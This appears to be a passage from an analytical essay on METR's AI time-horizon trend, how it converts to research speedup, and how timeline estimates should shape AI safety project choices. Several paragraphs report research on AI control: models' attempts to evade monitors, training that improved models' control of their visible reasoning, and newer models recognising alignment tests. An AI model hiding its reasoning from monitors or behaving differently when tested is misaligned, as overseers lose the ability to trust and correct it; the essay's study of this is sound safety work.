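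Outside METR's suite, longer tasks are not always harder for models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that models did almost as well on questions about hour-long videos as on questions about short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Price should roughly follow the hours of work, and Kwa wrote in January 2026 that he still didn't know why it didn't predict success.

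Epoch AI's essay gives the older example of chess, where this chart would have shown computers of the early 1990s with horizons of hours or days. Some researchers of that period thought chess was a good route to general intelligence, but the chess programs could do nothing else. A long horizon shows only that a machine does well on the kind of work tested.

One commenter on the "Length" post compared the horizon trend to scaling laws, which usefully predict how a model's error falls as developers add data and computing power, even though no one has derived them from first principles. The comparison is fair for forecasting results on more tasks like METR's. But the post is concerned with world-changing abilities such as inventing new science, and METR has no series of results for those.

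### Training for what a program can grade

Goel worries that companies train for the skills METR measures. He notes that descriptions of the tasks are public and that OpenAI has openly targeted similar skills in its Codex programming models. The "Length" post describes a broader version of the same bias. A benchmark needs tasks with exact criteria for success, and developers can train models on that kind of task. Benchmarks therefore tend to measure what models are unusually good at, even if no company tries to raise its score.

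Kwa largely accepts this. He writes that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models, so METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the companies do to avoid overstating the models' abilities. This is hard for METR because it is a small non-profit.

But training for a type of task is different from memorising the answers. A model that has practised thousands of programming problems and can now solve new ones has become better at programming. The bias is harmless if your project depends on AI agents writing and running experiment code. If it depends on research judgement, the chart may be tracking abilities that companies improve quickly while the one you need lags. METR's results from November 2026, in which models were still weaker on tasks that need judgement, fit this concern.

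If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, companies could use them to train AI research judgement in the way they now train programming. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts. But both papers under review were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate, and the study can't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. One of the outside AI reviewing tools also recommended accepting early drafts.

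### Different levels, similar growth

The best reply to these critics is that horizons in other fields start from different levels but often grow at similar rates. METR compared domains by applying its method to existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that require a model to use websites and desktop programs visually, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or roughly two years behind, but were growing about as fast.

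If the growth rates match, a lower level only means a delay. A 40-fold gap is 5.3 doublings and a hundredfold gap is 6.6, so the delay depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Doubling time in the weaker field | Delay for a 40-fold gap | Delay for a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 7 months | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
| 20 months | 8.9 years | 11.1 years |

The last row uses METR's estimated doubling time for Tesla's self-driving software, the slowest field in the comparison. Driving is included as a warning that growth rates can differ a lot once a system has to act in the physical world. Kwa also mentions an estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee is only about two minutes.

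Even for computer use, the evidence is thin. METR had only overall scores for some benchmarks, so it had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. On OSWorld, one of the two computer-use tests, most failures came from inaccurate mouse clicks. These failures may vanish after a single improvement, so progress may not follow a smooth trend. METR also notes that people may tend to publish benchmarks in fields that are about to progress quickly, which would make rapid growth look more universal than it is.

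The reply therefore works well for computer tasks with a clear right answer. Someone building safeguards for agents that operate office software could reasonably use METR's slope and add a delay. The reply doesn't work for video, where length barely affects difficulty, and nobody has tested it on choosing research questions or managing people. This lack of testing is especially serious for forecasts of automated AI research, because METR says the date of full automation depends on the last skills AI acquires.

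### From a horizon to research speed

Many safety plans depend on how much AI will speed up research. To estimate this from a model's horizon, a planner would need to know how people divide their time when working with an AI, which Kwa calls for measuring. The measurements would have to cover tasks of many lengths and models with many different horizons, and would require screen recordings or detailed logs. METR's *Notes* describes a small start, in which METR used 5,305 transcripts of its staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on their gains.

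The conversion also has to include work that AI doesn't speed up. If AI makes a share *s* of a project *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/k}$$

times faster. Suppose programming takes up 40% of a project. Making it ten times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.6, and even instant programming would only bring that to 1.7.

Kwa (2026) explored this problem with a two-hour game at METR. Three researchers acted out two working days with imaginary AI systems that had a 200-hour horizon, about 17 times that of the best models in February 2026. Most participants guessed they would get three to five times as much done as with those models. The imaginary agents carried out ideas almost as fast as the researchers could type them, so the researchers spent their time understanding results and checking work. Kwa then sketched a future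 six-week project in which agents would work for only about eight hours. Experiments, data collection and reviews by other people would take up most of the remaining time.

If a 17-fold longer horizon makes research three times as fast, speed grows roughly as the horizon to the power of 0.39, and each doubling of the horizon makes research about 31% faster. If it makes research five times as fast, the exponent is 0.57. Both speedups are guesses from a game, and Kwa says optimism may have inflated them.

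METR's two developer trials can be used to roughly estimate how AI speedup grows with models' time horizons. Developers in the first trial took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it, and the ten who returned for the second took 0.82 times as long, an improvement by a factor of 1.45. Over the same period, the best models' horizons grew by a factor of about two to five, depending on which models the developers used. If speedup grows as a power of horizon, the exponent is between roughly 0.23 and 0.54. The confidence intervals are wide and the returning developers held back some of their most suitable tasks, so the true exponent could easily be higher.

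These exponents suggest that going from a 12-hour horizon to a one-month horizon, an almost 14-fold increase, would make research between 1.8 and 4.5 times as fast. This range applies only to work that resembles the programming and data analysis behind the estimates. Where progress depends mainly on choosing the right question, there are no comparable measurements to put into the formula.

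## When an earlier or later date changes the best project

Suppose a researcher has worked through the earlier steps and knows exactly how likely AI is to automate AI research within a few years. That probability helps her choose a project only if a different probability would change her choice.

An invented example shows when this happens. Project A is quick and suits the AI systems of the next year or two, while project B is slow and pays off over a decade. She scores the good each would do, in arbitrary units:

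| | If timelines are short | If timelines are long |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 10 | 4 |
| Project B | 2 | 12 |

If *p* is her probability of short timelines, A is worth 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 4 + 6*p*, and B is worth 2*p* + 12(1 − *p*) = 12 − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.5, and A is better only when *p* is higher.

She starts with a 0.30 probability of short timelines and is working on B, which is worth 9 against 5.8 for A. Then METR publishes a striking result and she moves to 0.35. B is now worth 8.5 and A 6.1, so she should stay on B. The Claude Opus 4.5 result would have moved her about this far. It favoured the faster doubling rate by 1.2 to one, which takes her from 0.30 to 0.34 if we treat the faster rate as equivalent to short timelines. To reach 0.5, she would need evidence favouring short timelines by 2.3 to one.

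Changing projects also sets her back, because she would abandon half-finished work and have to learn a new area. If switching loses her one unit of value, she should move to A only if it beats B by more than one unit, which happens when *p* exceeds 0.5625. That takes evidence of three to one. Someone already working on A would lose the same amount by switching to B, and should do so only if *p* falls below 0.4375. When *p* is between those two figures, two researchers who agree completely about timelines can both be right to stay where they are, one on A and the other on B.

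### What a better forecast would be worth

The value of information is how much learning a fact before making a decision improves the expected result. If our researcher could find out for certain which timeline is true, she would have a 30% chance of choosing A and getting 10, and a 70% chance of choosing B and getting 12. That averages 11.4, compared with 9 if she continues with B. Perfect information is therefore worth 2.4 to her, or 2.1 if we count the loss from switching projects, and no forecast can be worth more than that.

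Real forecasts are worth much less. An investigation that identifies the right timeline 80% of the time, whichever is true, would add 0.8 to her expected result, before subtracting any loss from switching projects. If B takes a year and is worth 9 units, that gain equals about a month of work on B, so she shouldn't spend longer than that investigating. An investigation that is right only 70% of the time would be worth nothing, because even a result pointing to short timelines would raise her probability of them only to 0.5, where the projects are equal.

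She might also have a third project that is worth 8 whatever happens. It would be the best of the three when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.67. If it were worth 12 whatever happens, she could ignore timelines. People who say timelines rarely matter are mostly claiming that projects like this are common.

### Whether alignment researchers need a date

johnswentworth (2022), in *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment*, argues that people choosing what to study in alignment research can nearly always ignore the date. At any given moment, he says, a team would need about 18 months to build, test and deploy the best idea it already has. (He suspects that six months is closer to the truth, and adds the rest because people underestimate how long projects take.) If the takeoff of very general AI is further away than that, researchers should be improving their understanding and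 looking for better ideas. It makes no difference to them whether they have ten years or a hundred.

He gives a longer limit, about five years, for decisions about training people. A brilliant beginner may need three to five years of study before making important progress, while an experienced person can contribute immediately but may have little room to improve. Timelines affect the choice between them only if takeoff might come within that limit.

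In the comments, Daniel Paleka objected that he thought the date was closely related to whether the first dangerous systems would resemble current ones. That matters a lot for research because methods for understanding the inner workings of today's models might fail completely on a different design. johnswentworth agreed that the design matters, but said people should then study that question directly instead of estimating dates. Adam Jermyn replied that dates are informative in their own right. If humanity lost the ability to make chips, for example, timelines would lengthen, giving designs that nobody has invented yet time to overtake the current ones. Jermyn's argument is stronger, and johnswentworth himself accepted that the time left before current designs take off could affect which design gets there first.

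Another commenter pointed to research that needs many years before it produces useful results, such as work on defining what an agent is. johnswentworth answered that worthwhile theory solves problems shared by many approaches, so each advance helps with something soon. His work on abstraction began with theories of agents and turned out to be relevant to more practical methods, but one person's experience can't establish that research generally progresses this way. If some valuable research produces nothing until it is finished, its supporters need to know whether they have time to finish it.

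The same commenter asked whether he would care about timelines if deployment took five years instead of 18 months. He said he would care a little about the difference between ten years and a hundred, but still hardly at all about 30 versus a hundred. His argument therefore supports the more general rule that a date matters when it is close to the time a project needs.

Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, reached a similar conclusion about policy after around a decade in the field, including about four years at OpenAI. He thought the right actions, including better risk assessment, coordination between developers and the first serious regulation, were mostly the same for any reasonable date. He and his colleagues had been highly confident that language and image generation would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022, but this foresight did not help them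 prepare very much. People still had to examine each system when it arrived, and they could not have foreseen some of the risks.

One researcher replied that knowing the date would change their technical work. With five years left, they would scale up the best existing approaches, "warts and all". With ten, they would try to make conceptual progress, and with 20, they would mentor people and help build the field. They guessed that a quarter to a half of AI safety researchers would also find better timelines useful. They cared most about the ratio between dates, so they considered the difference between five and ten years important, but not the difference between 20 and 25.

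Carl Shulman raised a different problem for Brundage. Suppose a project is useful only if very general AI arrives within ten years. If the probability of that doubles, a funder can justify spending twice as much for the same result. By this reasoning, the move from 0.30 to 0.35 that left our researcher's choice unchanged would justify spending a sixth more on such a project. A budget can respond even to revisions that don't cross the threshold for switching projects. Brundage conceded that if he rewrote the post, he would mention funding and some alignment research as prominent counterexamples.

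### Whether takeoff within 18 months is now a live possibility

When johnswentworth wrote, most people who estimated timelines were very confident that takeoff would not happen within 18 months, but fewer can say so now. The philosopher Toby Ord's median estimate is 2038 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the rate of scientific progress, but in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he couldn't rule it out within nine months. Ryan Greenblatt has shorter timelines. According to a post by the forum user tlevin on the blog Multiplier, he gives about a 25% chance that AI will have fully automated AI research and development by September 2028. If we spread that probability evenly from late 2026, the chance of it happening within 18 months is about 20%.

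johnswentworth asked only for a "nontrivial probability", so on these forecasts his exception applies. Automating AI research isn't quite the same event as takeoff, but it is close enough that a researcher can't treat the chance as zero. She should now include short timelines in her calculation.

If the chance of short timelines is one in five, project B still beats project A by a wide margin, 10 to 5.2. For A to win at those odds, its advantage over B on short timelines would have to be more than four times B's advantage on long ones. So including short timelines in the comparison doesn't mean that everyone should stop looking for new ideas and deploy the old ones.

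The 18 months may also be out of date. johnswentworth agreed in the comments that if people can implement ideas faster, the period in which timelines matter becomes shorter. AI agents did all the engineering in the two research projects that Kirgis and colleagues set them. A team might therefore build and test an idea much faster now, but persuading a company to deploy it may take as long as ever.

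### Separating probability from leverage

Leverage is how much a project would achieve if a particular timeline turned out to be correct. The scores in the invented example are estimates of leverage, and misjudging them can matter as much as misjudging the date. If A is worth 20 on short timelines instead of 10, it becomes the better project at 0.31 instead of 0.5. The move from 0.30 to 0.35 then changes the choice, and A is just ahead even after subtracting what is lost by switching.

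In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from Forethought, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the common argument that work has more leverage on short timelines because fewer others will have had time to help and the danger is greater. They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each one is.

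They consider two ways to improve the long-term future. People can make it less likely that AI systems seize control from humanity, or they can make the future better if no such takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to stage a coup. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives a formula for the total:

$$\Delta EV = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

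*P* is the chance of avoiding a takeover, and *K* is the value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript *b* marks what happens by default, and *x* marks what happens after someone does the best they can with their resources. All four quantities depend on the timeline.

The left-hand term is the gain from preventing takeover. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth more in a world that would otherwise go well than in one that would probably go wrong for some other reason. The usual argument omits *K*<sub>b</sub> because it is based only on how much risk someone could remove.

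Forethought expects that people trying to prevent a takeover usually have more risk to remove if timelines are short. On longer timelines, governments and other institutions have more time to notice the problem and may solve it without help. But a group's resources can grow in the meantime. Forethought thinks the effective altruism community could keep growing at 10 to 25% a year, which would make it two to six times its present size after eight years.

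Growth of this kind is most useful to funders. If full automation comes in 2027, safety work will probably be short of skilled people rather than money, and funders will struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars well in the time available. On longer timelines, they can build up organisations gradually. They may also get a long period in which they can pay for AI researchers about as capable as people and easily add more. Someone who already understands the field and can start work today gains much less from waiting.

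Timelines affect work on improving a future without takeover differently. This work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely on longer timelines. Research would have progressed further, and AI would probably improve more slowly, giving people time to use weaker, trusted systems to oversee stronger ones. But current AI systems learn from human writing and may be unusually easy to align, which may not be true of later designs. Forethought isn't sure whether the possible improvement, *K*<sub>x</sub> − *K*<sub>b</sub>, is larger on long timelines. Understanding should be better by then, but safety researchers could lose their close ties to the leading companies if governments or Chinese developers took the lead.

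Forethought's advice therefore depends on the resource and the goal:

- People who can work directly on preventing takeover should concentrate on the shorter end of a two-to-ten-year range.
- Funders with the same goal should plan for dates closer to 2035.
- People trying to improve the future in other ways should concentrate on timelines of more than ten years, tentatively around 2045.

Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues that two people who assign the same probabilities to each timeline should still specialise differently if one works at a leading AI company and the other is in high school. The right timeline to plan for therefore depends on the person, which helps explain why arguments about it so often go nowhere.

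### The estimate of 30 to 50%

Forethought estimates that the future is worth 30 to 50% more if AI research is fully automated in 2035 than in 2027, provided there is no takeover. Taylor and MacAskill each multiplied four probabilities to get this figure:

| Chance of each, given no AI takeover | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
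| No other catastrophe, such as war or an engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well and bargain successfully | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

Taylor's estimate for the 2035 timeline (0.27) is 1.29 times her estimate for the 2027 timeline (0.21), and MacAskill's ratio is 1.54. Someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would therefore need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers can make that larger cut.

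This comparison treats the timelines as equally likely. A researcher who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 should double the requirement, to between 2.6 and 3.1 points. Preparation time also matters. When the note appeared in January 2026, almost two years remained for useful work on the 2027 timeline, and by the end of 2026 only one did. Anyone who needs a year of training would have almost no leverage on that timeline, however neglected it is.

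The estimate is fragile. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the future is worth less on short timelines, but in the table that row alone makes the 2035 future only 5 to 8% more valuable than the 2027 one. The row on good values adds 14 to 22%, and the row on reflection and bargaining adds 10 to 21%. Less extreme concentration of power also affects the good-values row, but Taylor calls her numbers in both the good-values and the reflection and bargaining rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure of his in the latter.

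Forethought also slightly misstates Taylor's product for 2045, giving 0.14 when her four probabilities multiply to 0.16. Correcting this lowers her estimate of how much better 2035 is than 2045 from 93% to about 75%.

Neither problem affects the general argument that people should consider the default value of the future as well as the risk they can remove. Taylor and MacAskill say the same, and add that they might easily find that the short timeline has the most valuable future if they repeated the exercise on another day. A planner can borrow their method but shouldn't use the 30 to 50% to settle a close choice.

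### Weighting dates by the decisions made then

The Multiplier post argues that people choosing careers should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, rather than when AI will reach some level of ability. Those decisions may come years before or after AI reaches that level. Greenblatt gives even odds that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031, yet he places 40% of the total importance of these decisions after 2036.

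The post's example is a two-year master's degree in public policy, starting in January 2027. The degree would make the student's later work 40% more effective through the end of 2036. If transformative AI is certain to arrive at the end of 2033, studying and then working for five years at 1.4 times the effect achieves exactly as much as working for all seven years.

The degree becomes the better choice when the student uses Greenblatt's spread of decisions instead of a single deadline. By taking the degree, the student loses the chance to influence decisions before 2029, which have 15% of the importance. But the degree adds 40% to the student's effect on decisions between 2029 and 2036, which have 45% of the importance. The gain is 18 points and the loss is 15.

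The last step is to adjust for leverage. The post assumes that work has three times as much effect on decisions before 2029 as on those from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much on later ones:

| When people make the decisions | Share of importance | Multiplier for leverage | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
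| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

The student now loses 44 points by taking the degree and gains about 17, so the student should start work immediately. tlevin warns that the multipliers may be totally wrong, since they are crudely adapted from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey. But starting immediately is the better choice as long as early work has more than 1.2 times the normal effect, and dividing the threefold figure by Forethought's 1.29 or 1.54 still leaves about two.

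In the same example, the student's opinion about leverage determines whether a modest change in timelines is worth acting on. Without the adjustment for leverage, the student would change plans if just over three percentage points of importance moved from after 2036 to before 2029. With it, the degree would look worthwhile again only if the share before 2029 fell from 15% to below 6%.

This method assumes that a year of work affects only the decisions people make around the same time. That is roughly true of a legislative aide, who has to be there when the decision comes up. It is much less true of a researcher, whose method from 2027 might still be useful to a company in 2032. A researcher therefore loses less by starting a slow project early. She could start from the same spread of decisions, but would also have to estimate how long her results would stay useful.

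### Planning for the cases in which the work counts

Researchers can plan without estimating dates or leverage. Isaiah Andrews, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did this in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research* (2026), notes for his PhD students. He says he is very unsure how capable AI will become, so he considers three cases.

AI might become better than people at all intellectual work, in which case a student's skills will probably be worth little whatever they study now. It might become excellent at things it already does fairly well, such as coding, writing and proofs, but stay poor at other things. Students would then do best with scarce skills that AI lacks, which on present evidence include taste, judgement and choosing good problems. Or AI might level off slightly above its current level, which Andrews finds implausible. Even then, students who can't use the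 tools well would be at a major disadvantage. He says GPT-5.4 Pro is already much better than he is at one kind of mathematical proof.

Andrews advises students to give little weight to the case in which AI surpasses people at everything, because every investment in skills would have a low return in that case. He recommends experimenting with AI tools, learning to check their output and attending seminars on applied research, all of which should help in the other two cases.

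The logic is sound. To choose between two options, add up the difference between them in each case, weighted by that case's probability:

$$\sum_s p_s\,\big[u(A,s) - u(B,s)\big]$$

Here *p*<sub>s</sub> is the probability of case *s*, and *u*(*A*,*s*) is the value of option *A* in that case. If both options are worth the same in some case, the difference is zero and the case drops out of the sum, however probable it is. Suppose a student is 90% sure that AI will surpass people at everything, and two courses would be equally valuable if it did. The student can correctly choose between them by considering only the cases that make up the other 10%.

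But a case can be ignored only for the options being compared. Andrews says his advice assumes the student will finish the PhD. He mentions that some people respond to the prospect of all-surpassing AI by earning as much as possible now, and declines to say whether they are right. For a student considering leaving, the case he sets aside could matter most, because in it a well-paid job now would be worth more than a doctorate.

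The difference also has to be close to zero, not just small. Suppose our researcher is 80% sure of short timelines but thinks almost nothing can help if they come true. She scores A at 4 and B at 1 on short timelines, and leaves the long-timeline scores at 4 and 12. If she dismisses short timelines as hopeless, she picks B, which scores 12 to A's 4. If she includes them, A is worth 4 and B is worth 3.2, so planning only for the world in which her work achieves most leads her to choose the worse project.

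Safety researchers have another reason to be careful with this advice. An economist can ignore the possibility of AI that surpasses everyone because it would make an economist's skills irrelevant. Many safety researchers are trying to prepare for that possibility, and work they finish beforehand might affect how it turns out. The advice also becomes weaker if the whole field follows it. If everyone abandoned short timelines as hopeless, nobody would do even the easy work that might help in them, and the next person to try could have an unusually large impact.

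Assuming whatever would make a project matter is most dangerous when a researcher does it several times. She might assume that timelines are long because her project needs ten years, that companies will adopt safety methods voluntarily, and that her own theory is correct. Each assumption sounds reasonable as a condition for her work to matter. But if each has a 30% chance of being true and they are independent, all three hold with a probability of less than 3%. A duller project that does even a little good in the other 97% of cases could easily be better.

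## Changes of research direction proposed because of the trend

People who accept METR's trend draw opposite conclusions from it. Some want to put off engineering projects because they expect AI to do the engineering soon, and others want researchers to hand their engineering to AI today. Some would drop slow theoretical work because they think nobody has time to finish it, while others would continue it so that AI can finish it. There is also a case for spending less effort on measuring the trend.

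### Leaving the engineering until later

Under a January 2025 proposal, researchers would start a large engineering project only if they had a clear reason to do it now. Otherwise, they would write a detailed plan and set it aside until AI agents were good enough to carry it out. The proposal assumes that AI will get better at writing research code much faster than at having good ideas. Its suggested guess is that coding time will halve every year, so the same engineering would take a quarter as long in two years.

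A project needs 12 months of work today. If a team waits six months and work becomes three times as fast in that time, the team can then finish in four months, for a total of 10. If work becomes *k* times as fast, the total is 6 + 12/*k* months, so waiting saves time only if *k* is more than two. If the time the project needs halves every year, *k* is just 1.4 after six months, and the team would finish after about 14.5 months.

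Astronomers and physicists have faced the same choice with computers. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999) shows that if computers double in speed every 18 months, people can finish a large enough calculation sooner by waiting before they buy one. With a wait of *w*, a job of length *T* and a doubling time of *D*, the total time is

$$w + T \times 2^{-w/D}$$

A short wait reduces this total only if *T* is greater than *D*/ln 2, or about 1.44 times the doubling time. For computers, the job must take more than 26 months. If coding speed doubles every year, the project must take more than 17 months, so the 12-month project is too short to benefit.

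METR's trend can be turned into a similar estimate with the guesses from Kwa's game, in which a 17-fold longer horizon made research three to five times as fast:

| Doubling time of the horizon | Speed-up after waiting six months | Project finished after |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7–2.2 times | 11–13 months |
| 131 days | 1.5–1.7 times | 13–14 months |
| 196 days | 1.3–1.4 times | 14–15 months |

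Waiting gets the result out sooner only with the fastest slope and the most optimistic guess. Speed-ups that have already happened don't count towards the factor of two. In a July 2026 note for METR, Kwa argued that coding agents alone probably make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as fast, citing Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. That comparison is with having no AI, so a team deciding whether to wait needs another doubling on top of it.

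The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of the year AI will have time horizons of years to decades on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* cites a similar ranking for safety research, in which attacking models to find their weaknesses is easier to automate than working out which threats matter. If either is right, a team could reasonably postpone building a large, well-specified testing platform but start on the threat model now.

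Even then, the work other than coding limits how much time waiting can save. If coding is three quarters of the work, it has to become three times as fast for a six-month wait to break even. If coding is half or less, waiting six months can't produce the result sooner, however fast coding becomes. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed said that forming hypotheses and planning take up relatively little of a project, which favours waiting. But they were describing projects in which people still wrote the code.

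A more serious problem is that all these sums assume a team starting today is stuck with today's tools. That is true of a space probe, which can't change engines after launch, and of a computer someone has already bought, but a software team can switch tools halfway. If a project would take 12 months with today's tools, and work becomes three times as fast after six months, a team that starts now does half the project in the first six months and the rest in two, finishing in month 8. A team that waits six months for the faster tools finishes in month 10.

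So waiting saves labour, but it doesn't produce an earlier result for most software projects. The first team worked for eight months, while the second worked for four and finished two months later. In general, each month of delay saves *k* − 1 months of work, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the team could do. A team that can complete ten small projects in the meantime should probably wait.

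*Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision* describes a case in which delay does no harm. Its example is an invented five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus. If new technology will make such research much faster, and the study would still be ready before anyone can reach the planet, starting now is a waste. Little safety research is needed that far in the future. Some of it clearly can't wait, such as finding a security flaw before attackers do or producing a demonstration to influence a current policy debate. Introducing a new research agenda is also urgent, because other people need time to take it up.

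The strongest objection is that a field that saves its effort for a final sprint may misjudge when the sprint must start. If the trend is slower, the problem is instead a long wait. At a doubling every 196 days, a team holding off for a threefold speed-up would wait between one and a half and two and a quarter years, and nobody would have the result in the meantime.

### Work for the systems that are about to exist

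A second group of proposals would prioritise research that developers can apply to current models or the next few generations. Much of this is AI control, the monitoring and restricting of a model so that it can't do much harm even if it is untrustworthy. The case for this research depends on very capable systems arriving within a few years and resembling today's. A method that needs five years of development would then come too late, while a decent monitor built this year could be running when it is needed.

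*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* starts from the same progress as the case for waiting, but argues that using AI for safety work should already be a priority, and lists projects that are feasible with existing models. It separates automating a process that people have designed, such as running a fixed series of tests on each new model, from automating research itself, including the ideas. The first kind needs no further progress in AI. Building it also lets a team find out where the agents fail, which it can't learn from planning alone.

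In early 2025, some people went further and concluded that safety researchers should join the leading AI companies, because the companies would keep their best models internal and outsiders would have little to contribute. A critic replied that openly available models had moved closer to the frontier over the previous year, and that researchers outside the companies mostly seemed better placed to do research than those inside. The counterargument was that insiders would matter most later, when the companies were close to very general AI and had shut outsiders out.

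The main weakness of quick, applied work is that it goes out of date, which happens sooner when the trend is faster. METR's notes contain several warnings of this. In August 2025, its researchers found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models all struggled to evade monitors. In April 2026, they found that a little extra training made four models better at controlling what they wrote in their visible reasoning, including on tasks unlike those used in training. The average success rate rose only from 2.9% to 8.8%, but many monitors depend on that reasoning being candid. By November 2026, recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because the test environment looked fake. An honesty test designed for 2025 models may therefore partly measure whether a newer model has noticed the test.

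Suppose a method stays useful for two doublings of the horizon. It lasts six months if horizons double every 89 days and 13 months if they double every 196 days. A slowdown would therefore make each piece of applied work more valuable, but it would also give slower projects time to finish, so applied work could still lose its advantage over them.

### Theory for AI researchers to continue

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) defends the work that short timelines seem to rule out. His main example is agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is and how it should make decisions, which people might need decades to turn into practical methods. He argues that they don't have to finish the work for it to be useful. If AI systems take over research in a few years, someone will have to tell them what to work on, and an incomplete theory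 makes a much better prompt than no theory. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about which problems matter.

This reasoning assumes that AI will become a capable researcher, but it doesn't depend on when. It also assumes a period in which AI can do good research while people still direct it and can trust what it produces. Several commenters thought the second assumption was the weakest part. If the AI doing the research is misaligned, giving it a half-finished theory of alignment solves nothing.

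Other commenters debated who would direct the AI. One expected most automated research to happen inside AI companies, whose leaders would not spend computing power on a theory they didn't respect. This commenter advised researchers to build credibility and a widely accepted account of how their theory would help, or their work might go unused. Another argued that no company keeps a long lead and at least one will probably keep selling access to its best model, so theorists could direct the AI themselves and should learn to do that well instead of trying to impress executives.

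The second view fits the years up to 2025 better, but it depends on the pace of progress. If horizons double every three months, a public model 90 days behind the best private one has half its horizon. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same delay would leave the public model with an eighth. Companies might also keep most of their computing power for their own research, or stop selling access to models that have become too dangerous. The case for public access is therefore weakest in the scenario that Nesov's proposal is meant for.

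The most direct objection is that short timelines cut the usefulness of unfinished theory by "probably a factor of 10", even if such work has some value for future AI. Theory also takes time away from monitoring, interpretability or policy. A mistaken theory could send the AI researchers in a bad direction, and people who already work on theory have an obvious motive to believe it will matter.

The factor of ten is a guess, but the invented example of projects A and B shows how much the decision depends on it. In that example, the slow project was worth 12 units on long timelines and 2 on short ones, and the researcher was indifferent when the probability of short timelines was 0.5. If short timelines cut the slow project's value by a factor of ten, to 1.2 units, she should switch at 0.48. If AI could continue the work well enough to preserve half its value, or 6 units, she should stay with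 theory until 0.67. Nesov's argument therefore barely changes the decision if the factor is ten, but someone who thinks the hand-off would work even moderately well should be much slower to leave.

*What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) suggests that theoretical work should produce precise questions to hand over to AI. Africa thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is turning vague worries into such questions, for instance defining deceptive alignment well enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. AI can propose 20 definitions, but he doesn't expect it to be able to judge reliably within the next 18 months which one captures the worry. In three of the five research agendas he discusses, researchers explicitly say they haven't yet found the right questions. AI can also continue more easily from a precise question than from partial results.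 If the trend slows, people will have longer to work on these questions themselves, so a slowdown would undermine this proposal less than the others.

### Getting ready to supervise AI researchers

A fourth proposal is to prepare now for the possibility that AI will do much of the research, leaving people to choose problems, give instructions and check results. Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that, quite optimistically, AI might make safety work three times as fast for one year and ten times as fast for another. That would add 11 years' worth of work, but he thinks delays in adopting the tools and other difficulties could waste half of it. On those numbers, preparation that saved a tenth of the added work would be worth about a year of the field's present output.

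In March 2026, METR ran a game in which researchers pretended to have AI with a 200-hour time horizon, to try to find out what to prepare for. The imaginary AI had an 80% time horizon of 40 hours and wrote as well as a new METR employee who had the relevant context. In the game, the rest of the world still had February 2026 technology. The players recorded in a spreadsheet what they and their agents did in each simulated hour, and Kwa decided whether the agents had succeeded.

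The players found that it no longer made sense to pick only their best idea, because the agents could carry out the best three at once. This made the work harder to keep organised. The agents could do perhaps 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks such as improving a well-defined score, so people had to arrange their projects to have such a task ready each evening. Tom Cunningham, one of the players, compared his role to that of a professor running a laboratory. He saw a danger in this, because professors often lack the time to check detailed arguments and their laboratories can end up producing superficial papers. He also expected junior people to struggle to contribute.

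Kwa's imagined six-week project includes 14 days for an AI company to review the findings, 10 days waiting for access to an unreleased model, and 6 days for contractors to check a sample of the results. A team could shorten those steps without better AI by agreeing on access and review in advance. Cunningham suggested having agents predict what reviewers would say, so that a team sends out a draft only when the real comments are likely to add something.

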